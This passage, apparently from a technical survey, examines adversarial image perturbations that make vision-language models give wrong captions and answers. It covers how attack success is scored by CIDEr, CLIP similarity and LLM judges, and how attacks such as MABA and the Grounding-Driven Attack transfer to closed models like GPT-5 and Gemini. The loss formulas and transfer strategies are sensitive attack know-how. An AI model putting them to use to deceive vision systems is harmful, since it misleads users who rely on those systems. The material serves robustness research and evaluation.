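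The first attack makes the model's 80 right answers wrong but also corrects its 20 errors. A judge that compared only the clean and attacked answers would still report a 100% success rate. The second attack does not change the 20 errors because they are already wrong.

More generally, if the clean accuracy is a and an attack flips a share s of all answers, whether right or wrong, the remaining accuracy is

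$$a(1-s) + (1-a)s = a - s(2a-1)$$

With a = 0.8 and s = 0.5, half of the answers change and accuracy falls to 50%. An attack that changes half of the right answers and none of the wrong ones lowers it to 40%. If the model was originally right only half the time, 2a − 1 is zero, and flipping its answers doesn't change its accuracy.

By this formula, QAVA's result on yes-or-no questions is consistent with either flipping about 23% of InstructBLIP's answers or replacing about 46% of them with yes or no at random. The second explanation seems closer to how a feature attack works, since nothing in its loss favours the opposite answer.

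Misleading a model on many questions with a single image is hard even when the attacker knows the questions. The end-to-end attack on all 50 test questions left yes-or-no accuracy at 71.13%. The attack has to change some answers from "yes" to "no" and others from "no" to "yes", so a perturbation that makes "no" more likely works only on the first group.

Accuracy can also fall far below one half. Zhang, Xie and colleagues ran QAVA with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which penalises the size of the perturbation instead of capping the change to each pixel. When they attacked the FlanT5-XL version of InstructBLIP using ten random questions, yes-or-no accuracy dropped to 18.41%. Many replies were probably no longer "yes" or "no", which may also have happened with VT-Attack on LLaVA.

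### Answers guessed from the question

Treating guesses as coin tosses underestimates how often they are right, because a question often gives away part of its answer. "What colour is the grass?" suggests "green" even to a model that can't make out anything in the picture, and "What is the man holding?" at least rules out "yes". Accuracy can therefore stay well above zero after an attack has made the image unreadable.

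This affects how to read reports of PGD attacks on LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 11B Vision, such as Promptfoo's *Adversarial Vision Degrades VLM*, an entry in a database of model vulnerabilities. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) published the figures in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*. They call the second model "Llama 3.2 Vision-8B-2", presumably because its language model has eight billion parameters. They attacked 500 VQAv2 samples and knew the question for each in advance. The table gives accuracy, with the drop in percentage points in brackets.

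| Budget | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Llama 3.2 Vision |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 87.4% | 42.8% |
| 2/255 | 80.4% (7.0) | 36.2% (6.6) |
| 8/255 | 79.0% (8.4) | 33.0% (9.8) |
| 16/255 | 76.8% (10.6) | 36.2% (6.6) |
| 128/255 | 67.4% (20.0) | 37.4% (5.4) |
| 255/255 | 51.4% (36.0) | 31.4% (10.2, from a clean 41.6%) |

Llama's largest drop, 10.4 points, came at 4/255. Fox and colleagues tentatively conclude that Llama is the more robust of the two because it lost fewer points at the largest budgets. At 8/255, however, Llama lost 23% of its clean accuracy, compared with less than 10% for LLaVA. Llama also answered most questions wrongly before the attack, so it had fewer correct answers to lose. Its clean score was far below the 75.2% that Meta reports, which Fox and colleagues attribute mainly to their own set-up, such as the prompt format.

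The attack seems to have been weak, since Llama's accuracy rose with the perturbation budget. A larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows, so accuracy under the best attack can't rise with it. At 2/255 the attack took only five steps. By comparison, the multi-answer pipeline brought the accuracy of the smaller LLaVA-1.5-7B close to zero at that budget.

The scoring was also lenient. A reply counted as correct if it matched any human answer, or if either text contained the other, so "no" could be marked correct when a human answer was "snow".

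A perturbation limit of 255/255 lets the attacker replace the picture with any image, yet LLaVA still scored 51.4%. Lenient scoring and a weak attack probably explain part of this score, and LLaVA probably got much of the rest by guessing from the question.

An evaluator can estimate how much of a model's accuracy comes from guessing by asking the same questions about a blank image. Suppose accuracy is 75% on clean images, 45% on blank ones and 48% under attack (invented figures). The attack has removed 27 points, which is 36% of the clean accuracy but 90% of the 30 points that depended on seeing the image. Accuracy under attack can also fall below the blank-image score, because a likelihood attack can push the model away from a correct guess.

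## How the success of an attack is measured

Researchers often use human captions to score an attack, even when the attack itself doesn't use any. Without them, an evaluator can compare the model's output for the attacked image with its output for the original, to see whether the attack changed the output. The evaluator can also compare the output for the attacked image with the image itself, to see whether the output is wrong.

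### A changed caption and a wrong caption

Suppose a photograph shows a dog lying on the grass in front of a fence with a red bicycle leaning against it. The model's clean caption is "A dog lying on the grass". The table shows whether the attack would count as a success under three measures, assuming neither judge makes a mistake.

| Caption after the attack | String comparison with the clean caption | Judge compares it with the clean caption | Judge compares it with the picture |
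|---|---|---|---|
| A puppy resting on a lawn | success | failure | failure |
| A red bicycle leaning against a fence | success | success | failure |
| A cat lying on the grass | failure | success | success |

The measures give different results in every row. The bicycle caption is true, but it mentions a different object from the clean caption, so a judge given only the two captions counts the attack as a success.

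The string comparison here is the Ratcliff–Obershelp method, as in *VisInject*. It finds the longest run of characters that two texts share, repeats the search on either side of that run, and divides twice the number of matched characters by the combined length of the texts. A similarity below 0.85 counts as a change. The cat caption shares 21 of its 24 characters with the clean caption, which gives 0.875, so replacing the dog with a cat doesn't count as a change.

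*VisInject* applied this string comparison and an LLM judge to the same 6,615 pairs of clean and attacked replies. The string comparison counted 66.4% of the pairs as changed, while the judge found a substantial or complete change in 46.6%. For Qwen2-VL-2B, the string comparison counted every pair as changed, but the judge rated many of the differences as slight and found a substantial or complete change in 56.2%.

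The bicycle caption should count as a successful attack if the attacker wants to hide the dog, but not if the attacker wants to spread false descriptions. Zini and colleagues define success as a description that no longer reflects the main content of the image, which would probably include the bicycle caption. Zhang, Bai and colleagues used a judge that accepts any plausible description, even an incomplete one, so the caption would not count as a success in their study. Success rates from the two studies therefore measure different things.

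### What a low CIDEr score means

A low CIDEr score can come from a false caption or from unusual wording. To find out how clearly wrong captions would score, Schlarmann and Hein shuffled 1,000 human COCO captions among the images 100 times. The average score was 3.01, with a standard deviation of 0.81. Their attack on OpenFlamingo at 4/255 lowered the score to 1.69, about 1.6 standard deviations below that average.

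The attacked captions' lower score doesn't mean they were more wrong than the shuffled ones, which still contain stock COCO phrases. If two attacks both bring the score to around 3 or lower, the difference between their scores is not good evidence that one does more damage.

The shuffled-caption baseline applies to short, COCO-style captions, but many recent models produce captions in a different style. In *On Evaluating the Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Yang and colleagues report both CIDEr and GPTScore, which is GPT-4o's rating of how closely a caption matches the human captions in meaning. The table gives both scores for clean images and for images altered by an older attack, AttackVLM, at 16/255. A perfect GPTScore on the table's scale is 100.

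| Model | CIDEr, clean | CIDEr, attacked | GPTScore, clean | GPTScore, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2, fine-tuned on COCO | 150.81 | 135.22 | 77.26 | 73.55 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 132.19 | 82.44 | 81.97 | 68.45 |
| InternVL3-8B | 61.89 | 52.90 | 79.82 | 68.85 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 47.61 | 57.81 | 79.56 | 61.29 |

On clean images, InternVL3-8B has less than half of BLIP-2's CIDEr score but a slightly higher GPTScore. Li and colleagues asked InternVL3 for one short sentence, so answer length alone can't explain the low CIDEr score. Recent models also have a wordier style. One largely accurate caption in the paper begins "A vibrant bouquet of purple and pink flowers is arranged in a white vase", while the human caption is "A vase of light and dark purple flowers in a white vase".

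On MiniCPM-o, the attack raised CIDEr by 10 points while GPTScore fell by 18. Judged by CIDEr alone, the attack improved the captions. The attacked captions may have been plainer and therefore closer to the COCO style, but Li and colleagues don't comment on the rise. On LLaVA-OneVision, the same attack lowered CIDEr by 38% but GPTScore by only 16%, so CIDEr can understate or overstate the damage depending on the model.

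Detailed descriptions make the problem worse. *X-Fusion* (2025) reports a CIDEr score of 0.00001 between human COCO captions and long captions from an InternVL model. An attack can't meaningfully lower such a score. An evaluator can check for this problem by shuffling a model's own clean captions among the images. If the shuffled captions score almost as high as the matched ones, CIDEr is the wrong measure for that model.

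### CLIP similarity and its moving baseline

CLIP similarity can be computed without a human caption. Lapid and Sipper used it to score both their non-targeted encoder attack and a targeted version that imitates the features of another image. In their results, the "no attack" columns give the scores of the human captions.

| Budget | Non-targeted: no attack | Non-targeted: attacked | Drop | Targeted: no attack | Targeted: attacked | Drop |
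|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.273 | 0.166 | 0.107 | 0.261 | 0.161 | 0.100 |
| 0.1 | 0.314 | 0.155 | 0.159 | 0.329 | 0.167 | 0.162 |
| 0.2 | 0.279 | 0.182 | 0.097 | 0.301 | 0.228 | 0.073 |
| 0.3 | 0.364 | 0.189 | 0.175 | 0.286 | 0.134 | 0.152 |

The non-targeted attack looks weakest at a budget of 0.3 when measured by the attacked score, but strongest when measured by the drop from the "no attack" score. Lapid and Sipper suggest that large perturbations leave visible artefacts, which may make the model less likely to assign wrong descriptions. We can't confirm this from the table because the "no attack" scores also change from row to row.

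Drawing a different random sample for each row would not alone explain those changes. With 1,000 images per row and a standard deviation of about 0.03, the average should vary by only about 0.001 between random samples. Something else must have differed between the rows, such as how the images were selected or scored. It is also unclear what the paper compared, because the text describes a similarity between an image and a caption, while the note above the table describes one between two captions.

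If the score compares a caption with an image, the clean image is safer to use than the perturbed one. CLIP is a neural network, so a perturbation made for another encoder may mislead it too. It is also safer to compute the score with a version of CLIP that the attacker did not use.

Even in a careful comparison, the grounding-driven attack of Zhang, Bai and colleagues lowered LLaVA's average CLIP similarity by only about 5%, although the judge counted more than half of the attacks as successful. It is hard to infer the number of false captions from such a small drop.

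CLIP also handles long or complex text poorly. *SPECS* (2025) attributes this to CLIP's 77-token limit and its weakness at compositionality, meaning how the parts of a sentence combine. Because of this weakness, CLIP may give similar scores to "a dog chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a dog". The token limit rarely affects one-sentence captions, but weak compositionality can hide an attack that keeps the same objects in the caption and changes what they are doing.

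### How two studies use LLM judges

Zini and colleagues use a judge that compares one-sentence descriptions of the clean and altered images, without access to the images themselves. They instruct it to return "true" if the descriptions differ in main idea, object or action, and "false" otherwise.

The test photographs come from ImageNet and often show one main object, so a caption is less likely to switch to something else in the picture than it would be for a busy street scene. The instructions still make it easy for an attack to count as successful. "A dog sleeping on the grass" and "A dog running on the grass" have the same main object but different actions, so the pair meets the condition for a non-targeted success. It also meets the condition in the paper's targeted test, which requires the same main idea, object or action.

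GPTScore instead compares the model's caption with human captions, and the model's caption only needs to match one of them. In the version Li and colleagues use, the main objects account for 40% of the rating, actions and relationships for 30%, attributes such as colour for 20%, and fluency for 10%. GPT-4o can add up to 0.1 for an especially faithful caption or subtract up to 0.1 for serious errors.

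Li and colleagues divide the ratings, here on a scale from 0 to 1, into four bands. The table shows the share of captions in each band before and after their attack at 16/255.

| GPTScore band | Meaning | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, clean | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, attacked | MiniGPT-4, clean | MiniGPT-4, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 to 1 | Meaning well preserved | 80.10% | 11.08% | 43.72% | 4.94% |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | Partly degraded or vague | 17.68% | 12.49% | 37.49% | 8.78% |
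| 0.25 to 0.50 | Meaning has drifted | 2.12% | 22.66% | 16.58% | 17.76% |
| 0 to 0.25 | Severely distorted | 0.10% | 53.78% | 2.21% | 68.52% |

The paper treats a score of 0.50 as the limit of acceptable meaning because over 95% of clean images score at least that high. This holds for five of the seven models with detailed results, but the share is about 90% for Phi-4-Multimodal and 81% for MiniGPT-4. Almost one in five of MiniGPT-4's captions would therefore count as semantically broken before any attack, so readers have to compare the results before and after the attack to see its effect.

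The bands distinguish degrees of damage that a single success rate does not, but the weights can produce strange results. Suppose all the human captions in the earlier example describe the dog. The false caption "A cat lying on the grass" loses the 0.4 for the main object but might keep the other 0.6, which would put it in the second band and within the acceptable limit. The true caption about the bicycle matches none of the objects or actions and might keep only the 0.1 for fluency, which would put it in the worst band. The true caption would score much higher if one human caption mentioned the bicycle.

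Li and colleagues also use GPT-4o-mini as a judge for some question-answering results, because BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4 don't reliably give short answers. It counts how many of the ten human answers match the model's answer in meaning. The other models' answers have to match the human wording under the usual VQA formula. A small difference in accuracy between the two groups may therefore come from the scoring.

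### How reliable the judges are

Judges agree with people better than the older scores do, at least for detailed captions. *CapArena* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2025) collected over 6,000 human decisions about which of two detailed captions describes a picture better, with ties allowed, and then tested how often automatic measures matched those decisions. The "easiest pairs" in the table come from models of very different quality. The last column shows how well each measure reproduced the human ranking of models, where 1 is a perfect match and negative values mean a partly reversed order.

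| Measure | Agreement, all pairs | Agreement, easiest pairs | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another human annotator | 68.3% | 81.0% | – |
| GPT-4o as judge | 62.8% | 74.0% | 0.930 |
| Choosing the longer caption | 58.5% | 67.2% | 0.710 |
| CIDEr | 38.4% | 37.8% | −0.279 |
| CLIPScore | 32.5% | 26.6% | −0.574 |

GPT-4o came close to human agreement, but simply choosing the longer caption was only about four points behind overall. The survey *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* (2025) is more favourable to learned measures, including CLIP-based ones, and finds that they remain fairly reliable for longer captions. It agrees that CIDEr becomes misleading.

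Neither study tested attacked images. Most of the captions in *CapArena* cover the main content of the picture, and the annotators had to decide which did so better. A strong attack can turn a caption about a giraffe into one about horses, and that difference is much easier to detect, so CLIP similarity and LLM judges probably do better on strong attacks than these figures suggest. For weak attacks, or attacks on robust models, the errors may be in small details like those *CapArena* tests.

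GPT-4o, when used as a judge, also did worst on small false details. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) compared it with human annotators on 120 descriptions of scientific figures. GPT-4o detected only 7% of the invented content that the annotators had marked, because it accepted plausible fabrications as valid. It also flagged missing information, such as the purpose of a chart, too often. An attack study that relied on this judge would miss successful attacks and could count correct but brief captions as successes.

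Judges can be too lenient with simple labels as well. *Towards Robust Evaluation of Visual Activity Recognition* (2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini whether a given verb described each of 100 images with human judgments. Both overestimated how often the verb was right, and they differed noticeably from each other.

*What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Four judge models from OpenAI and Google scored the same 250 answers from vision-language models, and the correlations between their scores ranged from 0.863 to 0.903. Human annotators then rated the appropriateness of one judge's decisions, those of GPT-5-mini, with a reported correlation of 0.820. Most disagreements came from superficial keyword matching or too much leniency. The annotators may have agreed more readily because they were rating the judge's decisions rather than scoring the answers themselves.

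The choice of judge can also favour some models over others. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), a test of 26 multimodal judges, cites earlier findings that judges rate outputs from models similar to themselves more highly. This matters more when a study ranks several attacked models than when the judge compares two captions from the same model, although a bias towards fluent text could still affect the latter comparison.

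*CapProbe* (2026) describes having the language model answer questions instead of giving a score. In the dog example, the model would read only the attacked caption and choose an answer to "What animal is on the grass?" The evaluator compares that choice with a known answer. This makes each decision easier to check, but someone has to supply questions and answers for every picture. If the caption mentioned only the bicycle, the model couldn't answer the question from it, so the evaluator could record an omission separately from a false statement.

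### Controls for noise, rewording and judge errors

A reported success rate r mixes the effect of the attack with the errors of the judge. Let s be the share of attacks that truly succeed, f the share of failed attacks that the judge wrongly counts as successes, and m the share of real successes that it misses. Then

$$r = s(1-m) + (1-s)f, \qquad s = \frac{r-f}{1-m-f}$$

Suppose the judge recognizes every successful attack but also counts 20% of the failed ones as successes. A reported rate of 93%, which Zini and colleagues found for Phi-3.5-Vision at their smallest budget, would then correspond to a true rate of about 91%, and a reported rate of 50% to a true rate of 37.5%. False alarms therefore inflate moderate success rates much more than those near 100%. Missed successes lower the reported rate. If the judge missed half of the successful attacks and raised no false alarms, a reported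 rate of 30% would correspond to a true rate of 60%.

Three controls help to estimate these errors:

- **Random noise of the same size.** The evaluator moves each pixel value up or down by the full budget at random, then captions and scores the image like an attacked one. Much weaker noise isn't a fair comparison, because PGD pushes many pixel values to the limit.
- **Repeated captioning of the clean image.** The judge compares two captions of the same unaltered picture. Greedy decoding would produce the same text twice, so the evaluator has to reword the prompt or sample the second caption. The share that the judge calls different is an estimate of f for a measure based on the clean output.
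- **Human checks.** People look at the clean picture and decide whether the attacked caption is true, without knowing what the judge decided. They should also see some captions of clean images, so that they can't assume every caption is wrong.

Zini and colleagues, Lapid and Sipper, and Li and colleagues report none of these controls. Li and colleagues give the full distribution of scores for clean images, which serves a similar purpose for a measure based on human captions. Zini and colleagues repeated their experiments four times and found standard deviations of at most 1.3 percentage points for non-targeted attacks. The rates are therefore stable, but they could still be wrong if the judge makes the same mistake in every run.

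The VT-Attack experiments come closer to a controlled study, with a noise baseline and outputs judged by hand. However, the noise was much weaker than the attack, so the baseline mainly measures the model's ordinary error rate. *VLATTACK* also included a human check, which suggested that its own success rates were too high.

*VisInject* randomised the order of the clean and attacked replies to prevent the judge from favouring a position. It also calibrated the judge against another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, which the paper describes as a "human labeller". On 100 pairs, the two models' ratings of how much the reply had changed had a weighted kappa of 0.64, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This comparison can't reveal mistakes that both models make.

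Even a small human check is useful. If people examine 100 randomly chosen captions, the margin of error for the share they judge false is at most about ten percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish an actual rate of 90% from one of 60%.

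## Carrying the attack over to models that cannot be opened

Commercial models such as GPT-5 run on their owners' servers, and the owners don't publish the weights. An attacker can still try a transfer attack, which computes a perturbation on an open surrogate model and uses it against the closed one.

Attacks usually lose much of their effect when transferred to another model. Zhang and colleagues' end-to-end attack on BLIP-2 succeeded on 84.4% of its captions. When they showed the same attacked images to other models, the success rate was 28.4% on LLaVA-1.5-7B, 26.8% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 23.0% on InternVL3-8B.

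### Where the perturbation loses strength

A transferred perturbation has to change the features that the other model's encoder computes, and this change has to pass through the adapter and the language model to alter the text. To test how much the encoder matters, Zhang and colleagues attacked LLaVA with perturbations made on four different encoders:

| Surrogate encoder | Success rate on LLaVA's captions |
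|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14, the type LLaVA uses | 55.4% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, a smaller version | 36.6% |
| SigLIP, another image-text encoder | 34.2% |
| DINOv2-B, an encoder trained on images alone | 19.6% |

The paper doesn't report how often the judge rejected LLaVA's captions of clean images, so some of the 19.6% may be judge errors or mistakes LLaVA would have made without the attack.

One reason for the loss is that models rely on different parts of a picture. Zhang and colleagues compared the 20% of patches that mattered most for each of two models, dividing the number of patches in both sets by the number in either. Two random sets would score about 0.11. SigLIP and CLIP ViT-L/14 scored 0.156, which is not much higher. LLaVA and CLIP ViT-L/14 scored 0.112, so the patches that mattered most for the encoder on its own overlapped no more than chance with those LLaVA used when generating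 text.

The attack's success also depends on parts of the model other than the image encoder's architecture. OpenFlamingo and LLaVA both use CLIP ViT-L/14, but the Grounding-Driven Attack succeeded on 99.8% of OpenFlamingo's captions and only 55.4% of LLaVA's. LLaVA-1.5's version of the encoder takes larger images (336 pixels a side instead of 224), which may explain part of the gap. Li and colleagues found a similar contrast between BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4, whose encoders have the same architecture. Under the same attack, BLIP-2's GPTScore was 56.14 out of 100, while MiniGPT-4's fell to 16.39. The BLIP-2 version in this test had an encoder and adapter fine-tuned on COCO captions, whereas MiniGPT-4's developers had trained only a linear layer. The two models also received different prompts, so training may not account for the whole difference.

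A larger language model gave little protection. Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Qwen2.5-VL-72B had similar scores under attack. The two largest InternVL3 models were more robust than the smaller ones, which Li and colleagues attribute to the larger models' vision encoder, which has six billion parameters instead of 304 million. These models also have larger language models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the encoder's effect.

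Image preprocessing can weaken a perturbation before it reaches the encoder. If the attack raises one pixel by 16 levels and lowers its neighbour by 16, the two changes cancel when the target model shrinks the image by averaging neighbouring pixels. Changes that move a group of neighbouring pixels in the same direction survive. A surrogate may resize images differently from the target model, since CLIP encoders usually take images of a fixed size while Qwen2.5-VL adapts to the resolution of the input.

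Attackers can reduce these losses in two general ways. They can optimise one perturbation on several surrogates at once, so that it doesn't depend on the quirks of one encoder. They can also resize or crop the image at random during the search, so that the perturbation doesn't depend on one exact position or scale.

### The Modality Alignment Breaking Attack

Li and colleagues designed the Modality Alignment Breaking Attack (MABA) to disturb both the unknown encoder and the unknown adapter. It uses one surrogate, CLIP ViT-L/14, with image encoder f and text encoder g. The starting point is an attack that moves the image's vector away from that of its caption y:

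$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \cos\big(f(x+\delta),\, g(y)\big)$$

MABA adds a penalty on features inside the encoder and a projector that stands in for the adapter.

The penalty acts on the differences between patches. Suppose an image has only two patches, with features (10, 3) for a dog and (10, −3) for grass. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 3) and (0, −3), the part specific to each patch. Stacked as rows of a matrix, these remainders have one nonzero singular value, 4.24, which measures how much the patches vary along one direction in feature space. If the attack shrinks this value to 1.41 and leaves the average unchanged, the features become (10, 1) and (10, −1), and the dog is harder to tell from the grass.

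In a real image the remainders have many singular values. If σ_i^{(l)} is the i-th largest in layer l, the penalty is

$$L_{\text{spec}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|}\sum_{l\in\mathcal{L}}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(\sigma_i^{(l)}\big)^{\beta}$$

Li and colleagues penalise the ten largest values in each of six middle layers, with β = 2.5. A value twice as large as another then contributes 5.7 times as much, so the attack concentrates on the directions in which the patches differ most.

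They chose this penalty after examining three earlier attacks that did not target singular values. All three lowered the ten largest values, even in encoders other than CLIP, and stronger attacks lowered them more. The next 40 values rose in relative terms. This pattern suggests the penalty should transfer between encoders, but it doesn't prove that lower singular values cause the false captions, since the drop could also be a side effect of any strong attack.

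The projector is a matrix A that reduces the image and caption vectors from 768 dimensions to 676. Li and colleagues train it to keep the dimensions in which a picture tells the most about its caption. Their measure is mutual information, which is zero when knowing one thing reveals nothing about the other. They estimate it with a small network m that scores pairs of projected vectors. In its standard form, the estimate is

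$$\hat I = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m\big(A^{\top}f(x_i),A^{\top}g(y_i)\big) - \log\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\,m(A^{\top}f(x_i),\,A^{\top}g(\tilde y_i))}$$

where y_i is the caption of image x_i and ỹ_i is a caption drawn at random. The estimate is high when matching pairs score well and random pairs score badly. Training adjusts A and m together to raise it. The attack then solves

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \cos\big(A^{\top}f(x+\delta),\,A^{\top}g(y)\big) + \lambda L_{\text{spec}}$$

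with λ = 0.36. The paper prints the signs differently, in a form that would enlarge the singular values if one maximised it, but the text says that the attack shrinks them.

The projector is only a rough substitute for an adapter, because it handles a single vector for the whole image, while LLaVA's adapter handles one for each patch, and it is not connected to a language model. Li and colleagues show that MABA lowers the mutual information between images and captions more than the other attacks do, but they report no captioning results for MABA without the projector, so the projector's contribution is unclear.

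### What MABA achieved, and with what help

The tests used 1,000 COCO images and 5,162 VQAv2 questions, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. None of the tested models used the surrogate's encoder. The table shows GPTScore and VQA accuracy. FOA was the strongest earlier attack on most of these models.

| Model | GPTScore: clean | FOA | MABA | VQA: clean | FOA | MABA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
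| BLIP-2 | 77.26 | 72.04 | 56.14 | 57.94 | 44.15 | 40.40 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 81.97 | 57.52 | 43.02 | 81.47 | 64.80 | 60.22 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 73.94 | 47.07 | 26.69 | 76.12 | 59.69 | 52.38 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.47 | 47.20 | 26.88 | 81.04 | 61.20 | 52.37 |
| InternVL3-8B | 79.82 | 43.01 | 27.17 | 79.54 | 61.07 | 54.17 |

Across the seven models in the study, MABA removed an average of 58.37% of the GPTScore and 31.63% of the VQA accuracy. As with QAVA, accuracy fell least on yes-or-no questions, from 82.74% to 68.73%. On open-ended questions, it fell from 67.07% to 37.60%.

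MABA depends heavily on human captions. The y in its loss is a ground-truth caption, and Li and colleagues train the projector on ground-truth captions from the COCO test split, from which they also drew the 1,000 attacked images. The projector may have learned from the correct captions of the images it helps to attack. Someone with an uncaptioned photograph would have to train the projector on other images and use a machine-written caption in the loss. The machine-written caption may weaken the attack only slightly, since the loss compares overall meaning rather than exact words, and swapping captioners made almost no difference to the Grounding-Driven Attack. The effect of training the projector on other images is harder to predict.

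The comparison with earlier attacks also favours MABA, because Li and colleagues scored every attack only by how far the output departed from the truth. The three baselines, FOA, AttackVLM and AnyAttack, are targeted attacks that pull a picture's features towards those of another picture, such as one of a man on a moped. Such an attack may use much of its budget to approach the target's features when a different direction would have damaged the original description more. However, FOA and AnyAttack had the advantage of three surrogate encoders, while MABA used one.

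An appendix gives a fairer comparison, against non-targeted attacks that also used captions. The task was image-text retrieval, in which a model matches pictures with captions. On Flickr30k with the TCL model, MABA removed the correct match from first place in 68.39% of cases in one search direction and 67.45% in the other. The best earlier attack, SA-AET, did so in 58.69% and 61.74%. MABA therefore still does better than attacks with the same goal, although retrieval doesn't test whether a model writes false captions.

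### Using a machine-written caption to choose the pixels

The Grounding-Driven Attack (GDA) works from a machine-written caption. An existing method, Grad-ECLIP, scores how much each patch contributes to CLIP's match between the picture and that caption. For "a dog on the grass", the patches showing the dog should score highly. The high-scoring patches overlapped better with the ones LLaVA used, scoring 0.223 on the overlap measure above, which means the two sets shared about 36% of their patches, compared with 20% by chance.

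GDA then gives the high-scoring regions a larger share of the perturbation. If M is the map of scores, enlarged to the size of the image with N pixels, the limit at pixel p is

$$\varepsilon_p = r\varepsilon + \frac{M_p}{\sum_q M_q}\,(1-r)\,\varepsilon N$$

The attack gives every pixel the base amount rε and uses the map to divide up the rest. Within these limits, it uses the feature and caption losses described earlier.

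In this formula, ε is the average limit per pixel, but elsewhere it is the maximum. With ε = 8/255 and r = 0.2, the base amount is 1.6 levels. If the dog fills a quarter of the picture and the map gives all the dog's pixels the same score and the rest zero, each dog pixel may change by 27.2 levels. The other attacks in the study could change each pixel by at most eight levels.

Setting r to 1 gives every pixel the same limit and allows a direct comparison. The table shows success rates on Flickr30k captions at 8/255. The feature-distance attack comes from *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?* (Dong and colleagues, 2023) and needs no caption. VT-Attack, described earlier, uses a caption in only one of its losses.

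| Attack | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature distance | 38.4% | 25.0% | 24.2% |
| VT-Attack | 46.0% | 31.4% | 31.6% |
| GDA, equal limits | 48.8% | 31.2% | 35.4% |
| GDA, concentrated limits | 55.4% | 39.0% | 41.2% |

With equal limits, GDA has little or no advantage over VT-Attack. Most of its gain comes from allowing larger changes where the caption's objects are, which is useful for deciding where to place a perturbation. Concentrating the changes did not make the images look worse overall as measured by structural similarity to the originals, which was 0.916 for GDA and 0.898 for VT-Attack. However, this measure is averaged over the whole picture, so it can miss visible changes to the main object.

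GDA's advantage over the feature-distance attack is even smaller on visual question answering. Averaged over eight models, the error rate on TextVQA was about 42% for clean images, 62% under the feature-distance attack and 64% under GDA. A question about a shop sign may depend on letters that a one-sentence caption never mentions, so an attack guided by that caption can focus on the wrong part of the picture.

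### Perturbations from a trained generator

All the attacks above run a new search for each image. An alternative is to train a neural network that produces the perturbation in a single pass. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Transferable Perturbations for Image Captioning*, did this for captioning models of the older convolutional and recurrent design. They trained a generator on 6,000 Flickr8k images to fool one such model, and combined three losses:

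- The first lowers the cosine similarity between the clean and altered image features.
- The second separates the altered image from its true caption in a space that two additional networks share.
- The third raises the captioning model's loss on the correct caption.

Only the feature loss needs no caption. In a test on Flickr30k, using a model with the same architecture but different training data, it lowered the CIDEr score from 47.2 to 35.0. The second loss alone lowered it to 27.3, the third to 26.8, and all three together to 22.4. The feature loss thus achieved about half the reduction of all three combined.

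The generator also transferred better than several attacks that searched separately for each image. The table shows CIDEr scores for COCO captions from a model with an unfamiliar architecture, at a perturbation limit of 16/255.

| Perturbation | CIDEr | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 117.2 | – |
| Random noise | 115.5 | – |
| One gradient step | 87.8 | 0.1 s |
| Repeated gradient steps | 94.2 | 3.5 s |
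| Chen and colleagues' 2017 attack | 88.7 | 44 s |
| Trained generator | 73.5 | 0.5 s |

Attacks with repeated steps transferred worse than single-step attacks. Wu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since a long search can exploit details that exist only in the surrogate. The generator has to work on thousands of pictures, which favours more general patterns. The transferred attacks still do much less damage than white-box attacks, and the models are now obsolete.

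*DarkLLM* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to current models. A language model with one billion parameters takes an instruction describing the attack and passes a vector to a generator. The generator receives this vector and random noise, but not the picture, so the same perturbation can be added to any image. For non-targeted attacks, the training loss uses no captions. It is the cosine similarity between CLIP's features for clean and altered images, with a varied pool of CLIP models as surrogates.

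At 12/255, DarkLLM's non-targeted success rate on captions was 19.3% on COCO and 19.0% on Flickr30k. X-Transfer, an earlier method that also uses the same perturbation for every image, reached 21.0% and 18.5%. The paper describes DarkLLM as slightly better than X-Transfer on captioning, but its results show this only for Flickr30k.

DarkLLM did much better when the task used a CLIP encoder directly, with an average success rate of 76.5% across seven image classification datasets and four CLIP encoders it had not trained on. The scoring differs between tasks, but the gap fits the earlier evidence that changing an encoder's features doesn't always change a language model's output. Finding a single perturbation that works on all images is also harder than making one for each image, so DarkLLM's low captioning rates don't show that caption-free losses in general transfer badly.

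### Results on closed models

Wu and colleagues gave an early example of transfer to a commercial captioning service. The service described the clean image as a puppy on grass and the altered one as a man on a path in the woods. They tested the service in Chinese, although they had trained the generator with English captions. The example is a single hand-picked image, so it shows only that such an error was possible. According to Li and colleagues, Dong and colleagues' 2023 work on Google Bard was the first to reveal that commercial vision-language models were vulnerable to transfer attacks.

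Two studies from 2026 report non-targeted results on more recent services. Li and colleagues tested MABA on three:

| Model | GPTScore: clean | MABA | VQA: clean | MABA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.49 | 42.13 | 80.88 | 62.23 |
| Claude 4.5 | 81.29 | 43.99 | 72.41 | 61.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.95 | 39.11 | 79.71 | 57.90 |

On the closed models, MABA cut the GPTScore by half on average, somewhat less than on the open models. Li and colleagues suspect that the closed models connect vision and language in ways that their projector doesn't imitate well. Since the architectures are secret, differences in the encoder or in preprocessing could explain the result equally well. The perturbation budget was 16/255, which is large enough to be visible.

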